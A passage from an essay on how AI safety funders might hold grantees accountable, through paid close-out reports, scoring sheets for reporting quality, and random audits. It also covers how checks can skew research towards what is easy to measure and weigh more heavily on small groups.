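Funders can also pay for information whether or not it is favourable. Part of Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI was a "participation grant", which recognised the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review and didn't depend on a favourable verdict. A funder could similarly hold back the last 5% of a grant until the group publishes a close-out report, whatever the results. For Larch that would be $30,000, the same as the expected cost of candour in the earlier example. Larch could collect the money for a bland report too, so the funder would have to specify the contents, starting with a list of every project that used the grant. Timaeus's close-out report was informative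 partly because it went through the original projects one by one.

Funders could publish these reports themselves, including those from groups that have since closed, along with a count of the funded projects that led to no publication.

### Should funders use a scoring sheet?

In 2025 the former head of CAIP, a US group that promoted AI legislation, criticised AI safety funders for judging applications informally. The critic had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges scored each application against written criteria and applicants could see everyone's scores. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance.

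According to the critic, none of the five largest institutional AI safety funders applied formal criteria to most governance applications, and nobody on their grantmaking teams seemed to have made grants at a traditional foundation. The critic argued that funders therefore couldn't be sure they were following their own priorities rather than backing people they liked. The critic would let grantmakers override the scores from formal criteria if they explained why in writing.

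The critic sent the five funders a draft a week before publication. Several people offered corrections, but the critic thought none of them affected the main point. The critic had an obvious interest, having run a group that depended on such donors and never learned what they expected. The complaint also mainly concerns governance work, such as policy papers and lobbying. For technical research, at least one of these funders once gave detailed written reasons, though not a score, in the 2016 review of MIRI.

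Alignment has no equivalent of an apartment. Points for keeping pledges would favour groups that pledged little, and points for papers would favour groups with many small successes. A funder could instead score how well a group reports its work. Larch's model report for 2027 might do like this:

| Criterion | Points available | Larch's score |
|---|---|---|
| Lists every project, including failures | 3 | 3 |
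| Gave dated odds in advance and scored them | 3 | 3 |
| Says which failures are informative, and why | 2 | 2 |
| Releases the code and data behind its main claims | 2 | 0 |

Larch scores eight out of ten in a year when its detector failed every test, and a group with a hopeless agenda could score ten. The score should therefore affect how much a funder believes a report, but the funder would still have to judge separately whether the agenda is worth supporting.

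### The cost of being checked

Checks can also draw research towards whatever is easy to measure. Some entrants in ARC's contest asked for trained networks, which are what ARC ultimately cares about. Its staff replied that a contest with trained networks would be harder to design. Once the organisers fixed a way of generating the networks, entrants could use a lot of computing power to fit a predictor to them beforehand, and methods like ARC's would struggle to compete. Random networks make a fairer contest, but they are less like the systems that worry people. If funders began to judge ARC by contest scores, ARC would have a reason to stay with random networks for longer than it should.

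Checks take up a larger share of a small group's resources than of a large one's. Suppose a funder's rules on forecasts, project lists and close-out reports take 15 working days a year, regardless of group size. A researcher working alone would lose about 7% of the year. Larch's four researchers would lose under 2% of their combined time, and a group of fifteen would lose less than half a percent. At $100 an hour, a 100-hour review would cost $10,000, nearly a quarter of the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of about $43,000.

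Funders could reduce this burden by asking every small grantee for a one-page list of projects and auditing a few at random. With 100 grants of $43,000 and audits that cost $20,000 each, auditing everyone would cost $2 million, almost half as much as the grants. Auditing eight would cost $160,000, or under 4%. In the earlier example, exaggerating was no longer worthwhile for Larch once the chance of discovery passed 7.5%. Eight random audits would be just enough to deter it if each one caught any exaggeration, which is realistic only for claims an auditor can check.
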